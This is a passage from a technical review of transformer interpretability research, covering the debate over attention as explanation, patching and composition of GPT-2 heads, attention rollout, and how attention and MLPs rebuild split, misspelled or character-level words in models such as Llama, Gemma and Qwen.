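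The main exception was a task in which the network classified patients as diabetic or not from their hospital notes. A few words are nearly decisive in this task, and changing the weights did change the output for patients classified as diabetic.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no working model had produced these alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen them separately for each text, so a network might not be able to learn to produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a decision can have several valid explanations, so finding a second one doesn't refute the first.

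They repeated the experiments on the same kind of network. First, they forced it to attend evenly to every word. This lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, by less than 0.01 on three of the six tasks. They dropped two of the three, which involved sorting news or newsgroup posts by topic, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". They kept the third, on film sentences, as a borderline case. They then retrained the network on the remaining four tasks with different random seeds to see how much the attention weights vary between seeds, and found that they varied a lot on one task.

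They also trained complete networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights could not differ from the original's as much as those Jain and Wallace had found. They then tested whether the weights contain useful information by giving them to a simple network that sees each word in isolation. The table shows that network's F1 scores.

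| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network more than the weights it learned itself, so they contain information about which words matter. The alternative weights were much worse on three of the four tasks, even though the network that produced them made nearly the same predictions as the original network.

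The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations convincing and confirmed that very different weights can lead to the same predictions. They conclude that the answer depends on whether an explanation has to be faithful, meaning that it describes how the model reached its decision, or only plausible to a person. The claim that a model reads corrupted text by focusing on clean characters needs a faithful explanation, and the evidence for attention is weaker for faithfulness than for plausibility.

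Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's attention was hard to interpret because each hidden state already contains information about the surrounding words. Attending to "was" can therefore give the model information about the whole review. The same can happen in a language model from the second layer onwards. The hidden state at a selector may contain information about the letters before it, so a head that attends to the selector could be collecting letters even though its clean-attention score would be low.

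### Newer evidence from language models

*Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, a 2025 survey, reports that attempts to settle the dispute were inconclusive, and people still use attention weights to measure importance. For example, *AttnTrace* (2025) traces a model's answer to malicious text in its prompt by averaging the attention that each prompt token receives over all heads and layers. Averaged weights may well be enough to find a suspicious passage, which is easier than explaining how the model uses it.

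*C2DLM* (2025) gives an example from a diffusion language model in which the word "Hormones" receives more attention than "Exercise", but "Exercise" ranks higher once the weights take the length of the value vectors into account. The large-scale removal tests by Cunningham and Cirone are much stronger evidence that raw weights mislead than this single example.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, asked a more direct question, which is whether making a model attend more to certain tokens improves its predictions. They chose articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which other work had suggested help models keep track of context. In every head and layer, they added a fixed bonus δ to the attention score of these tokens before the softmax:

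new score(i, j) = score(i, j) + δ if token j is one of the chosen kinds, and score(i, j) otherwise

Setting δ to 2 raised attention to these tokens by 16 to 24%. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve significantly. OPT-1.3B did slightly better over short distances and slightly worse over long ones, with a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse, though that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these tokens matter because of what their hidden states contain, not because of how much attention they receive.

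I'd expect a weaker conclusion to hold up better.

The bonus applied to every head at once, including heads that may need to attend elsewhere, so losses in some heads could have cancelled gains in others. Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results are for distances of 40 or more. The experiment does show that more attention to a useful kind of token doesn't automatically help, which is a reason not to assume that a model reads better because some of its heads attend to clean characters.

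### What predicts a head's effect in GPT-2?

Chan and colleagues tested heads on text that was actually corrupted. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in all, and either replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones or shuffled a stretch of about the same size. They then used activation patching to restore each head's clean output, one head at a time, and measured how much of the damage this undid:

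recovery = 100 × [O(patched) − O(corrupted)] / [O(clean) − O(corrupted)]

O is either the model's average prediction loss or how much its generated text differs from what it generates from the clean passage. A recovery of 0% means that restoring the head made no difference, and 100% means that it undid all the damage. For example, random replacement raised the average loss from 3.9 to 8.6. If restoring one head lowered the loss to 8.3, its recovery would be 0.3/4.7, or about 6%.

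They compared recovery with four scores for each head. Three depend on where the head attends:

- The previous-token score is its average attention to the token just before the current one.
- The duplicate score uses a random sequence of tokens repeated twice, and measures attention from each token in the second copy to the same token in the first.
- The induction score uses the same sequence, but measures attention to the token that came next in the first copy. Heads with high scores can help a model continue a repeated passage.

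The copying score depends only on what the head writes, not on where it attends. For each of 5,000 random vocabulary tokens, Chan and colleagues passed the token's initial vector through the head's output-value part and then through the model's final matrix. The score is the share of tokens that ranked among the top five predictions produced from their own vectors.

The table shows the rank correlation between each score and recovery.

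| Score | Loss, random replacement | Generated text, random replacement | Loss, shuffling | Generated text, shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 0.736 | 0.661 | 0.603 | 0.344 |
| Previous-token | 0.147 | 0.218 | −0.011 | −0.036 |
| Duplicate | 0.163 | 0.026 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Induction | −0.153 | −0.173 | −0.017 | 0.053 |

The attention scores hardly correlate with recovery, while the copying score correlates strongly with it in all but the last column. The attention scores are much better at predicting how a head's attention changes. Under random replacement, heads with high induction scores tended to spread their attention more widely (a correlation of 0.571), while the copying score had little relation to this change (0.134). Selecting heads by attention alone would therefore have given a different set from the heads whose restoration helps most.

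Copying heads might simply be in influential layers or write longer vectors, so Chan and colleagues averaged the results for each head and adjusted for its layer and the size of its output-value matrix. For the loss, the correlation was still 0.733 under random replacement and 0.505 under shuffling. For generated text, it was 0.782 and 0.437. But they warn that the results "do not establish a copying-specific causal mechanism", because copying heads could have more influence on the output for some other reason.

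The patching method may also favor copying heads. On clean text, a copying head's output contains the identities of the original tokens. Random replacement removes some of those tokens from the text, and patching puts the missing information back. A high recovery therefore doesn't show that the head could have found this information in the corrupted text, as a head that removes noise would have to do. The correlations are lower with shuffling, which keeps all the tokens. This is consistent with the bias being part of the explanation.

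The comparison also covers only three attention scores, none of which measures a preference for uncorrupted tokens. A score that did might predict recovery better than those three.

As with the typo heads of Tsuji and colleagues, a large change in a head's attention doesn't show whether the head is helping. In an earlier blog post on the same model, *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently*, emilyzfliu selected the heads whose attention concentrated or spread out the most under corruption, and switched them off one at a time. When the corruption replaced characters, switching off either of two heads in the last layer brought the output closer to the output on clean text, so these heads had been making the output worse. When it shuffled tokens, switching off some of the selected heads did further damage, so they had been helping. With random tokens, switching off most of the selected heads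 made almost no difference. The post covers only a few heads and counts any change above 0.15% as an effect, so its labeling of individual heads as helpful or harmful is tentative.

Patching requires each position in the corrupted text to have a counterpart in the clean text, so Chan and colleagues could not use it for typos or other character changes. Invisible-character injection breaks this requirement completely, because the clean run has no separate output for each letter or for the selectors. The patching results therefore come only from text in which every token is still a normal piece of a word, and no head has to assemble a word from its letters.

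## What do MLPs and composition across layers add?

Turning the separate letters t, h and e into "the" probably takes more than one attention head. A head can bring the letters together at one position, but something still has to recognise them as a word. Zhuo and colleagues gave composition across layers and the MLPs as two reasons not to infer a mechanism from their attention map. Composition makes the map hard to interpret because a head that attends only to noise tokens may be collecting letters that an earlier head copied to those positions. The MLPs don't appear on the map at all, yet experiments on split words suggest that much of the process of forming a word happens in them.

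### A noise token can hold a letter

The clean-attention score classifies each position by the character that was originally there, which is accurate only in the first layer. In later layers, each hidden state also contains what earlier heads and MLPs added.

Under 1-Inj, "the" becomes six tokens: t, ?, h, ?, e, ?, where each ? is a selector. Suppose an early head always attends one token back. It copies the t onto the first selector, the h onto the second and the e onto the third. At the last selector, a later head attends equally to the three selectors and not to the letters, so its clean-attention score is 0 and its cell on the map is white. But the hidden states it reads contain t, h and e, so it can copy all three letters to one position.

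The same early head can also make a later head look cleaner than it is. The token before the h is a selector, so the early head copies information about the selector onto the h. A later head that attended only to letters would score 1, but part of what it passed on could be noise.

Something like the first case happens when a tokeniser splits a word into several pieces. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split English words that Llama2-7B normally reads as one token. Near the end of the network, they measured the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state of the whole word. Some splits produced a hidden state close to that of the whole word, and others did not.

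To test whether the middle pieces pass information along, they paired splits that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant, ic, ipa, tion" and "part, ic, ipa, tion". In each pair, only one word came close to its whole-word state. In the run on that word, they replaced the hidden states at the middle pieces with those from the other run. Because the middle pieces are the same in both words, their hidden states can differ only in information from the first piece. The replacement lowered the last piece's similarity to the whole-word state by up to 9% for words of three pieces and up to 21% for words of five.

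These drops are larger than they look, because even a complete failure in the tests on two-piece words would lower the similarity by only about 55%, from about 0.95 for the right word to 0.43 for the wrong one. In the five-piece words, each middle position mattered for just two or three layers, and these layers came about one layer later with each step along the word, as we would expect if information passes from each piece to the next.

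The experiment shows that models store information about one token at another token's position and read it from there, which is all the toy case requires. It doesn't show that models use noise tokens in the same way, because the middle pieces are parts of the word.

### Query, key and value composition

The toy case is an example of value composition. The LessWrong post *formalizing composition* distinguishes three kinds of composition by which part of the later head the earlier head's output affects.

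| Kind | What the earlier head changes | Possible example in corrupted text |
|---|---|---|
| Query composition | Where the later head attends from a given position | An early head records at each letter which letter came before it, and a later head uses both to choose where to attend |
| Key composition | Which positions attract the later head's attention | An early head marks each letter that follows a space, and a later head attends to the marked letters |
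| Value composition | What information the later head passes on | An early head copies letters onto selectors, and a later head collects them there |

Elhage and colleagues distinguish value composition from query and key composition. In value composition, one head moves information and a second moves it again, so the pair acts like a single "virtual" head whose attention map is the product of the two heads' maps. Query and key composition change the attention pattern itself, so no product of maps can represent them.

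The best-known example of key composition is the induction head, which lets a model continue a sequence it has seen before. Suppose a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again. The model can predict "Sally" in two steps:

1. At "Sally", an early head attends to the previous token and writes "the token before this one was Aunt" into the residual stream.
2. At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches keys that contain this information. The head therefore attends to "Sally" and copies it, which makes "Sally" more likely to come next.

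The early head's attention map shows only attention to the previous token, and the induction head's map shows a link from "Aunt" to "Sally". Neither map shows that the second pattern depends on the first. Someone who saw only the second map might conclude that the induction head attends to names. Elhage and colleagues ruled out such explanations in their small models by showing that the heads still worked on repeated sequences of random tokens.

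A head that attends to clean characters could depend on earlier heads in the same way. If so, describing the head as a noise filter would leave out the part of the model that distinguishes letters from noise.

### How many combinations are there?

Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so there are 1,248,000 pairs in which one head could feed another in a later layer (780 pairs of layers times 1,600 pairs of heads). Each pair could compose in three ways. There are also about 632 million chains of three heads. If information can pass through any one head in each layer or skip that layer's heads, it has 41^40 possible routes through the network, or about 3 × 10^64.

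Most of these combinations probably don't matter. Elhage and colleagues estimated how strongly two heads compose by multiplying their weight matrices. For key composition, the score is

composition = ‖W_QK · W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_QK is the later head's combined query-key matrix, W_OV is the earlier head's combined output-value matrix, and ‖ ‖ measures a matrix's size as in the formula for CKA. They subtracted the score expected for random matrices. In their two-layer model, most heads showed no substantial composition, although they later corrected the diagram of these scores because of a software bug. In a separate test, removing the contributions of virtual heads made little difference to the model's predictions. They warn that virtual heads may matter more in larger models.

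The composition score depends only on the weights, so it can show which heads are able to compose but not which ones do so on a given text. It may also miss some pairs. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026) instead compared the subspaces that heads read from and write to. On a task in which the model must work out which of two people receives something, their method recovered known connections between heads more clearly than the composition score did.

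Another way to narrow the search is to find the layers where a model still needs information from earlier tokens. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben Artzy and Schwartz (2024) replaced the hidden states of all earlier tokens with random vectors at one layer, then ran the later layers as normal. On questions about capital cities, three models of 6 or 7 billion parameters kept their normal accuracy if that layer was in roughly the top 30%. If it was much earlier, accuracy fell to almost nothing. They also replaced the hidden state of "Italy" with that of "France". The models answered "Paris" when the replacement came early and "Rome" when it came in the top third.

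This suggests that the top layers matter less for reading the question, so a dark cell there is weaker evidence about noise removal than one near the bottom. Arithmetic may be an exception, since a model trained for mathematics tolerated the random vectors only in about the top 10% of layers on sums of single-digit numbers. The attention map comes from maths problems, so its upper heads may well help solve them even if they do little to recover the text.

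### Combining the maps with attention rollout

Attention rollout tries to correct for the mixing of information across layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed it as an estimate of how much each input token contributes to a hidden state several layers later. For each layer, they average the attention maps of all heads into one matrix A. They then mix it with the identity matrix I, which represents the information that stays at its own position in the residual stream:

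Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

Multiplying these matrices across layers gives the rollout. For two layers,

rollout(i, j) = sum of Â₂(i, k) · Â₁(k, j) over every position k

Each term is one path from input token j to position i through position k. *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) shows such a sum for three tokens, which gives three paths from an input token to a position in the second layer.

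The table applies this to the toy case, assuming one head per layer. It shows how the last selector's total is divided among the six tokens.

| Method | t | ? | h | ? | e | ? | Share on letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later head's map | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Product of the two maps | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0 | 1 |
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.5 |

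The simple product recovers the letters perfectly, but rollout gives them only 0.5, the same as an even spread of attention would give under 1-Inj. This is because rollout assumes that half of what the later head reads at each selector is the selector itself. A real head could read the copied letter and ignore the selector, since, as Elhage and colleagues note, a head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a residual stream that may have thousands.

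Averaging over heads hides even more. If one head in each of two layers of Qwen3-14B carried out the toy algorithm, the path through both heads would get a weight of (0.5/40)², or 1/6,400. Rollout also takes the attention weights as given, so it can't explain why a head attends where it does. It leaves out the value vectors and the MLPs as well.

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each token in turn with a marker for an unknown word, measured the effect on the prediction, and compared these effects with the scores that raw attention and rollout gave the tokens. In the last layer, the rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout, but in the first layer it was 0.69 for raw attention and 0.32 for rollout. Raw attention may therefore be most informative in the first layer, where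 information from different positions hasn't yet mixed.

Rollout's advantage over raw attention largely disappeared in a larger model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients in the last layer was 0.13 for rollout and 0.09 for raw attention. Abnar and Zuidema themselves urge caution because the method makes "many simplifying assumptions".

Abnar and Zuidema also warn that rollout favors early tokens in models that read from left to right, which include all the chatbots discussed here. Attention to the first token makes this much worse. If every later position puts 80% of its attention on the first token in each layer, rollout moves 40% of the remaining total to that token at every layer, and after ten layers only 0.6% is left for the rest of the text. They suggest adjusting for the number of tokens each position can attend to, but this would not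 correct for a preference for the first token.

### How MLPs help to form words

A head adds up vectors from different positions, and a sum alone is a poor way to recognise a combination. Suppose the numbers t, h and e are each 1 if a head has delivered that letter and 0 if it hasn't. An MLP can compute

max(0, t + h + e − 2)

which is 1 when all three letters are present and 0 otherwise. This could serve as a crude detector for "the". A real detector would also need the order of the letters, or it would respond to "hte" as well.

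An MLP could also remove noise without attention. A selector is recognisable from its own vector, so an early MLP could write the negative of that vector and leave the position nearly empty. Elhage and colleagues found MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which may be a sign of such deletion. A later head that spread its attention evenly would then score only 0.25 under 3-Inj, but nearly everything it collected would come from letters.

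Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for the point where a model recognises a word from its pieces. They split single-token words into pieces, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and gave Llama2-7B the pieces after 100 tokens of ordinary text. At each layer, they compared the hidden state at the last piece with the input vectors of the whole vocabulary and checked whether the original word's vector was the closest. This test is much stricter than requiring a high cosine similarity, because the original word's vector has to be closer than thousands of others.

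When Kaplan and colleagues split correctly spelled words into unfamiliar pieces, the original word came first in more than 80% of cases around layer 15 of 32. When they instead swapped, deleted or inserted a letter, it came first in about 40%. The original word came first at one or more layers in 93% of cases for split words and 66% for misspelled ones. The model can therefore often recover a misspelled word internally, but much less reliably than a split one.

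Words that are never a single token have no whole-word vector to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore inserted the hidden state of the last piece into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With hidden states from layers 5 to 7, the model repeated 64% of the words, even though it had never received such vectors as input in training. It could not repeat about 23% of the words from any layer's hidden state.

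In the vocabulary test, MLP outputs matched the intended word in at least one layer for 70% of misspelled words, usually a few layers before the hidden state did. For words with common endings, such as "eat" and "ing", removing the MLP outputs that matched the whole word, which occurred in about 5% of layers, cut the recovery rate from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random MLP outputs had little or no effect.

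Some of this drop is built into the experiment, because the hidden state is a sum that includes the MLP outputs, and subtracting the ones that most resemble a word makes the sum resemble it less. A second experiment avoids this problem by checking the model's answers. When a country's name was split into two pieces, the model named its capital correctly 88% of the time. Removing random MLP outputs lowered this to 74%, and removing those that matched the country's name lowered it to 41%. The MLPs clearly supply information that the model uses, though some of them could be strengthening a word that the model had already recognised.

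### Separating attention from the MLP

Busigin and Pinter separated the two contributions with pairs of two-piece words. In one set, the words in each pair share their last piece. For example, "po, or" produces a hidden state close to that of "poor", but "err, or" does not produce one close to that of "error". Both runs start from the same vector at the last piece, so any difference must come through attention. In the other set, the words in each pair share their first piece, as in "fo, lder" and "fo, od", so attention can bring in almost the same information for both.

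They copied one component's output at the last piece from the successful run into the failed one. They then measured how far the hidden state moved towards the successful word, where 100% means it came as close as in the successful run. Each set had more than 6,000 pairs.

| Output copied, second layer of Llama2-7B | Pairs that share the last piece | Pairs that share the first piece |
|---|---|---|
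| Attention | 53% | 1% |
| MLP | 28% or less | 53% |

They conclude that attention brings in a signal from the first piece and the MLP combines it with the last. The 53% for the MLP alone doesn't prove this, because the copied output might only contain information about "lder". But copying a single MLP output also had an effect when both words had the same last piece, peaking at 28% in the third layer, so the MLPs' output must depend on both pieces.

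The signal from attention was weak and came mostly from a few heads. Three of the 32 heads in the second layer together closed 39% of the gap. The vectors they wrote had an average cosine of 0.053 with the vector of the whole word, so they hardly resembled it. The same split between attention and MLPs appeared in all twelve models that Busigin and Pinter tested. In models with rotary position embedding, most of the process took between one and five layers. Longer words took more layers, but even six-piece words in Llama2-7B were mostly complete by the seventh layer.

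If Qwen3-14B works similarly on corrupted text, the heads that matter most for forming words should be in its early layers. But injection may well spread the process over more layers, because it turns even a short word into many tokens.

Kaplan and colleagues describe the MLPs as retrieving words from an inner lexicon. Busigin and Pinter argue instead for a continuous transformation. When they multiplied the MLP's output by factors between 0 and 1, the similarity to the whole word rose smoothly with the factor, from 0.78 to 0.95. This doesn't rule out a lexicon, because they scaled the output after the MLP had computed it. If the MLP had looked up a stored vector for "poor", adding more of that vector would also have increased the similarity smoothly. Scaling the signal that enters the MLP would be a better test.

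### Do particular neurons fix typos?

Tsuji and colleagues looked for neurons in the MLPs that deal with misspellings, where a neuron is one of the numbers that an MLP's nonlinear function produces. As with their typo heads, they compared each neuron's activity on text containing typos to its activity on clean text and on correctly spelled text split into as many pieces as the text with typos. They called the 0.5% of neurons with the largest increase "typo neurons" and switched them off by setting their output to zero. The table shows the percentage of words that Gemma 2 then named correctly from their definitions.

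| Model | Neurons switched off | Clean text | One typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 100 | 86 |
| | Random 0.5% | 98 | 87 |
| | Typo neurons | 84 | 73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 100 | 93 |
| | Random 0.5% | 99 | 96 |
| | Typo neurons | 93 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 27B | None | 100 | 95 |
| | Random 0.5% | 98 | 94 |
| | Typo neurons | 96 | 91 |

The typo neurons matter more than random neurons in every model, which was not true of the typo heads. But they don't seem to specialise in typos. In the 2B model, switching them off lowered the score by 16 points on clean text and 13 on text with a typo. The drops were 7 and 3 points in the 9B model, and 4 points on each in the 27B model. Tsuji and colleagues accept that these neurons may also process general features of grammar and word structure.

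Random neurons are also a weak comparison. Tsuji and colleagues chose the typo neurons for their high activity, but many random neurons may be nearly inactive, so setting them to zero would change little. A fairer control would zero neurons that are as active as the typo neurons but respond no more to typos than to clean text.

All three model families had many typo neurons in their middle layers. Gemma 2 also had many in its early layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also had many in their late layers. Tsuji and colleagues suggest that Gemma 2 fixes typos while combining word pieces, and that the other two do so while preparing the next token.

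The paper's own comparison of right and wrong answers casts some doubt on this. In the 9B and 27B models, more of the typo neurons were in the early layers when the typo led to a wrong answer. Some of these early neurons may be responding to the damage or even adding to it. The typo neurons that were more common when the model answered correctly were slightly later, between about 20% and 40% of the way through the network. Each group had only 100 examples, and the typos in the failed cases may simply have been harder to read.

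### Can researchers now trace the MLPs?

Newer methods, such as attribution graphs, make it easier to follow a computation through both heads and MLPs. An attribution graph shows how a model reached a particular output. Its nodes are features, which are patterns in the model's internal activity that people can often label, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". Its connections show how much one feature contributed to another. Earlier graphs took the attention weights as given, so for the "Aunt Sally" prompt they showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku had copied "Sally" from the earlier text, but not why it had attended there.

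*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added the missing explanation of why a head attends where it does. An attention score depends on the hidden states at two positions, one through the query and the other through the key. If each hidden state is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. The largest terms show which features made the head attend.

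In the "Aunt Sally" example, some heads moved information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, as in the simple account of an induction head. The heads that then attended back to "Sally" responded both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only in their effect on the relevant heads' attention scores. The model then predicted generic names for an aunt instead of repeating "Sally". This is much better evidence than an attention map because it identifies which features the heads responded to and shows that the output depends on them.

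The number of possible paths through the heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by extracting features at every layer, so that each connection spans only one layer. But the contributions through the MLPs are then no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the prompt studied. The method also doesn't fully explain why a head attends to one position over another, since that depends on the scores at every position. With rotary position embedding, distance also affects the scores, so features would explain little about heads that always attend a fixed distance back.

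Researchers may also be able to trace MLPs without extracting features first. They turned to features because single neurons often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Extracting features usually requires training a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a computation can be described as compactly with MLP neurons as with features from sparse autoencoders. On a test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behavior. Using neurons directly avoids training an extra network for each model, so studying the MLPs of a model such as Qwen3-14B should take less compute.

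The examples in both papers use ordinary text, and corrupted text would be harder to trace. Under 3-Inj, a 60-token problem might grow to 960 tokens, which would give heads about 256 times as many position pairs to connect. Tracing a single corrupted word in a short sentence would be a more practical start.

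## What have interventions shown about how models reassemble words?

Models seem to read spelled-out words by rebuilding them in their early layers, and they need attention between the letters of each word to do it. Yang and colleagues reached this conclusion while studying why models cope so well with character-level tokenisation. They looked for the original words in the hidden states, removed them, and then blocked attention between letters of the same word. The experiments make a good case that early attention within words matters, but they don't explain why some models read spelled-out text so much better than others. They also didn't test how a model filters noise, since the text contained no noise characters.

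### Finding the original words in the hidden states

Yang and colleagues tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.2-3B on four sets of multiple-choice questions about science and common sense. At every character position j and layer L, they compared the hidden state h(j, L) with the model's input embeddings, the vectors that the model looks up for each token before the first layer. The five best matches count as guesses:

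guesses(j, L) = the five tokens t with the highest E(t) · h(j, L)

Here E(t) is the input embedding of token t. The recovery score is the share of original tokens that turn up among the guesses at any position:

recovery(L) = (different original tokens among the guesses) / (different original tokens)

For example, "What is natural gas?" has 20 characters and would normally be about five tokens. The 20 positions give up to 100 guesses. If those guesses include every original token except "natural", the score is 4/5, or 0.8.

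The scoring is lenient, since it allows a hundred guesses for five tokens and doesn't penalize wrong ones. But random guessing can't explain a high score, because these vocabularies contain more than 100,000 tokens. A more serious concern is that a model could produce "gas" at the end of "natural" by predicting what comes next. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the count using only the guesses from a word's own characters. The scores were slightly lower, but the pattern across layers and models was the same. It also held when they allowed from 1 to 20 guesses per position, and when they split words at random into larger pieces.

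Some tokens are too easy, though, such as a question mark, which is a single token in both tokenisations and leaves the model nothing to rebuild. Longer tokens are a better test, and the models differ a lot on them. Qwen recovered 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. Llama fell from 89% to 72%, while Gemma scored about the same on both (83% and 82%).

The two models also recover words at different stages. Gemma recovers most words in its early layers, while Llama recovers only about a quarter of them there and most of the rest in a second jump in the middle and late layers.

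### Removing the recovered words

A hidden state could contain a word that the model never uses. To test for this, Yang and colleagues subtracted each word's direction from the hidden states at its characters:

new h(j) = h(j) − (h(j) · w) w

The vector w is the word's output embedding, which the model's final matrix uses to score that word as the next token. The intervention applies the subtraction at every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last.

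Accuracy dropped substantially when the subtraction started in the early layers, where words first become recoverable. As the starting layer moved later, accuracy rose quickly and eventually levelled off. In Llama, starting early caused a large drop even though few words were recoverable at that point, while starting after the second jump made little difference. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model relies mostly on the words recovered early and that the later ones are largely redundant.

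Starting the subtraction earlier could do more damage simply because it covers more layers, but comparing two starting layers is still informative. Suppose accuracy is 50% when the subtraction starts at layer 5 and 85% when it starts at layer 10. The treatment is identical from layer 10 onwards, so the 35-point difference must come from subtracting at layers 5 to 9. This supports the claim that early layers matter. It is weaker support for the claim about Llama's first quarter of words, because subtracting early may also stop the other words from forming later.

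The main weakness is that Yang and colleagues don't report a control in which they subtract the direction of some other word. If word vectors share a large common component, as hidden states do, then subtracting "balls" from the letters of "bolts" might do almost as much harm as subtracting "bolts". The drop in accuracy would then show that the hidden states are easy to damage, not that the model relies on the recovered word.

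The experiment also has two technical problems. First, it detects words with input embeddings but removes them with output embeddings. These are the same vectors in Gemma but separate ones in Qwen2.5-7B, so in Qwen the experiment removes a different direction from the one it used to detect the word. Second, the formula removes a word's direction completely only if w has length 1, and the paper doesn't mention rescaling it. If w has length ℓ, the formula multiplies the component along w by 1 − ℓ². A length of 0.5 would leave three quarters of the component, and a length of 2 would triple it and reverse its sign.

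### Blocking attention within words

For the third experiment, Yang and colleagues stopped the characters of a word from attending to one another. They did this by changing the attention scores before the softmax:

score(j, k) = −∞ for all positions j and k in the same word

Since exp(−∞) is 0, these pairs get no attention. All other scores stay the same, so a character can still attend to other words, and later words can still attend to it.

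Masking from the early layers onwards lowered accuracy substantially, much more than masking only the later layers. When Yang and colleagues then masked just the first five layers, recovery measured in the whole network fell in all three models on all four sets of questions. This agrees well with the patching experiments of Busigin and Pinter, in which models with rotary position embedding did most of the joining of word pieces within one to five layers.

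However, the formula covers the case j = k, so as written it also stops a character from attending to itself. Yang and colleagues describe the mask only as blocking attention between characters. The difference could matter because some heads attend mainly to the current token, and the full mask would force them to attend elsewhere. Suppose that at the last letter of "France", a head gives 0.5 of its attention to that letter, 0.3 to the other five letters and 0.2 to the rest of the text. If the mask blocks only the other five letters, the last letter's share rises to 0.71 and the rest of the text gets 0.29. If the mask blocks the last letter too, the rest of the text gets all the attention, five times as much as before.

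Applying the same mask to normally tokenised text would be a simple check. Each word is one token in such text, so the mask would block only a token's attention to itself. If accuracy also fell there, part of the effect on spelled-out text would come from something other than joining letters.

A matched control would also mask the same number of positions outside the word, such as the characters just before it. Yang and colleagues don't report one, but they do use a single example to address the concern that masking simply breaks the model. They spelled out "What is the capital of France?" and masked attention only within "France". The probability of "Paris" fell from 0.9998 to 0.18, barely ahead of "Rome" at 0.17, and most of the other leading answers were also cities, including Berlin, Madrid and Nairobi. The model evidently still processed the question as a request for a capital but had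 lost most of the information about which country.

This is striking because the final position could still attend to all six letters of "France" separately, yet that wasn't enough once the model couldn't combine them at an earlier position. But the result comes from only one question, and the mask may have blocked each letter from attending to itself.

### Better controls on split words

Busigin and Pinter ran the kind of controls that are missing here, but on words split into two pieces rather than on single letters. They had found that copying the attention output from a word that the model rebuilt, such as "po, or", into the run on one that it didn't, such as "err, or", moved the hidden state towards "poor". To test whether this effect is specific to word pieces, they repeated this with pairs of ordinary words, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Copying closed 51% of the gap between the two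 runs for split words and 6% for ordinary pairs.

Copying the attention output also changed the model's predictions. Without any copying, the model's top next-token prediction in the failed run matched its prediction after seeing the other word in the pair intact ("poor" in this example) only 3.5% of the time. Copying the output from the successful run raised this to 27.6%, while copying it from an unrelated word gave 3.9%. So the improvement depends on which information is copied, and simply disturbing the model at that point doesn't produce it.

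When they copied the parts of a head separately, nearly all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and copying the attention pattern made almost no difference. This bears directly on attention maps, because the effect came from the information the heads picked up rather than from any difference in where they attended.

Where a word is split can affect whether a model reassembles it, even when the letters and their order stay the same. After "ad, vanced", Llama2-7B predicted much the same continuations as after the whole word "advanced", such as "technology". But after "advance, d", it predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the d were the start of "draft" or "diet".

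### Does word recovery explain robustness?

If models rely on word recovery to read spelled-out text, we might expect models that recover more words to lose less accuracy. The table shows each model's highest recovery score in any layer (in percent) and the accuracy it lost (in percentage points).

| Benchmark | Gemma-2-9B: recovered | Lost | Qwen2.5-7B: recovered | Lost | Llama-3.2-3B: recovered | Lost |
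|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 96.8 | 3.5 | 53.8 | 2.3 | 69.9 | 35.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 96.6 | 4.0 | 55.4 | 4.0 | 71.2 | 33.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 96.4 | 5.9 | 51.1 | 9.1 | 55.9 | 33.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 95.7 | 7.8 | 51.6 | 8.2 | 58.6 | 30.8 |

Llama recovers more words than Qwen on every benchmark but loses far more accuracy. On ARC-Easy, Qwen recovers barely half of the tokens but loses only 2.3 points of accuracy.

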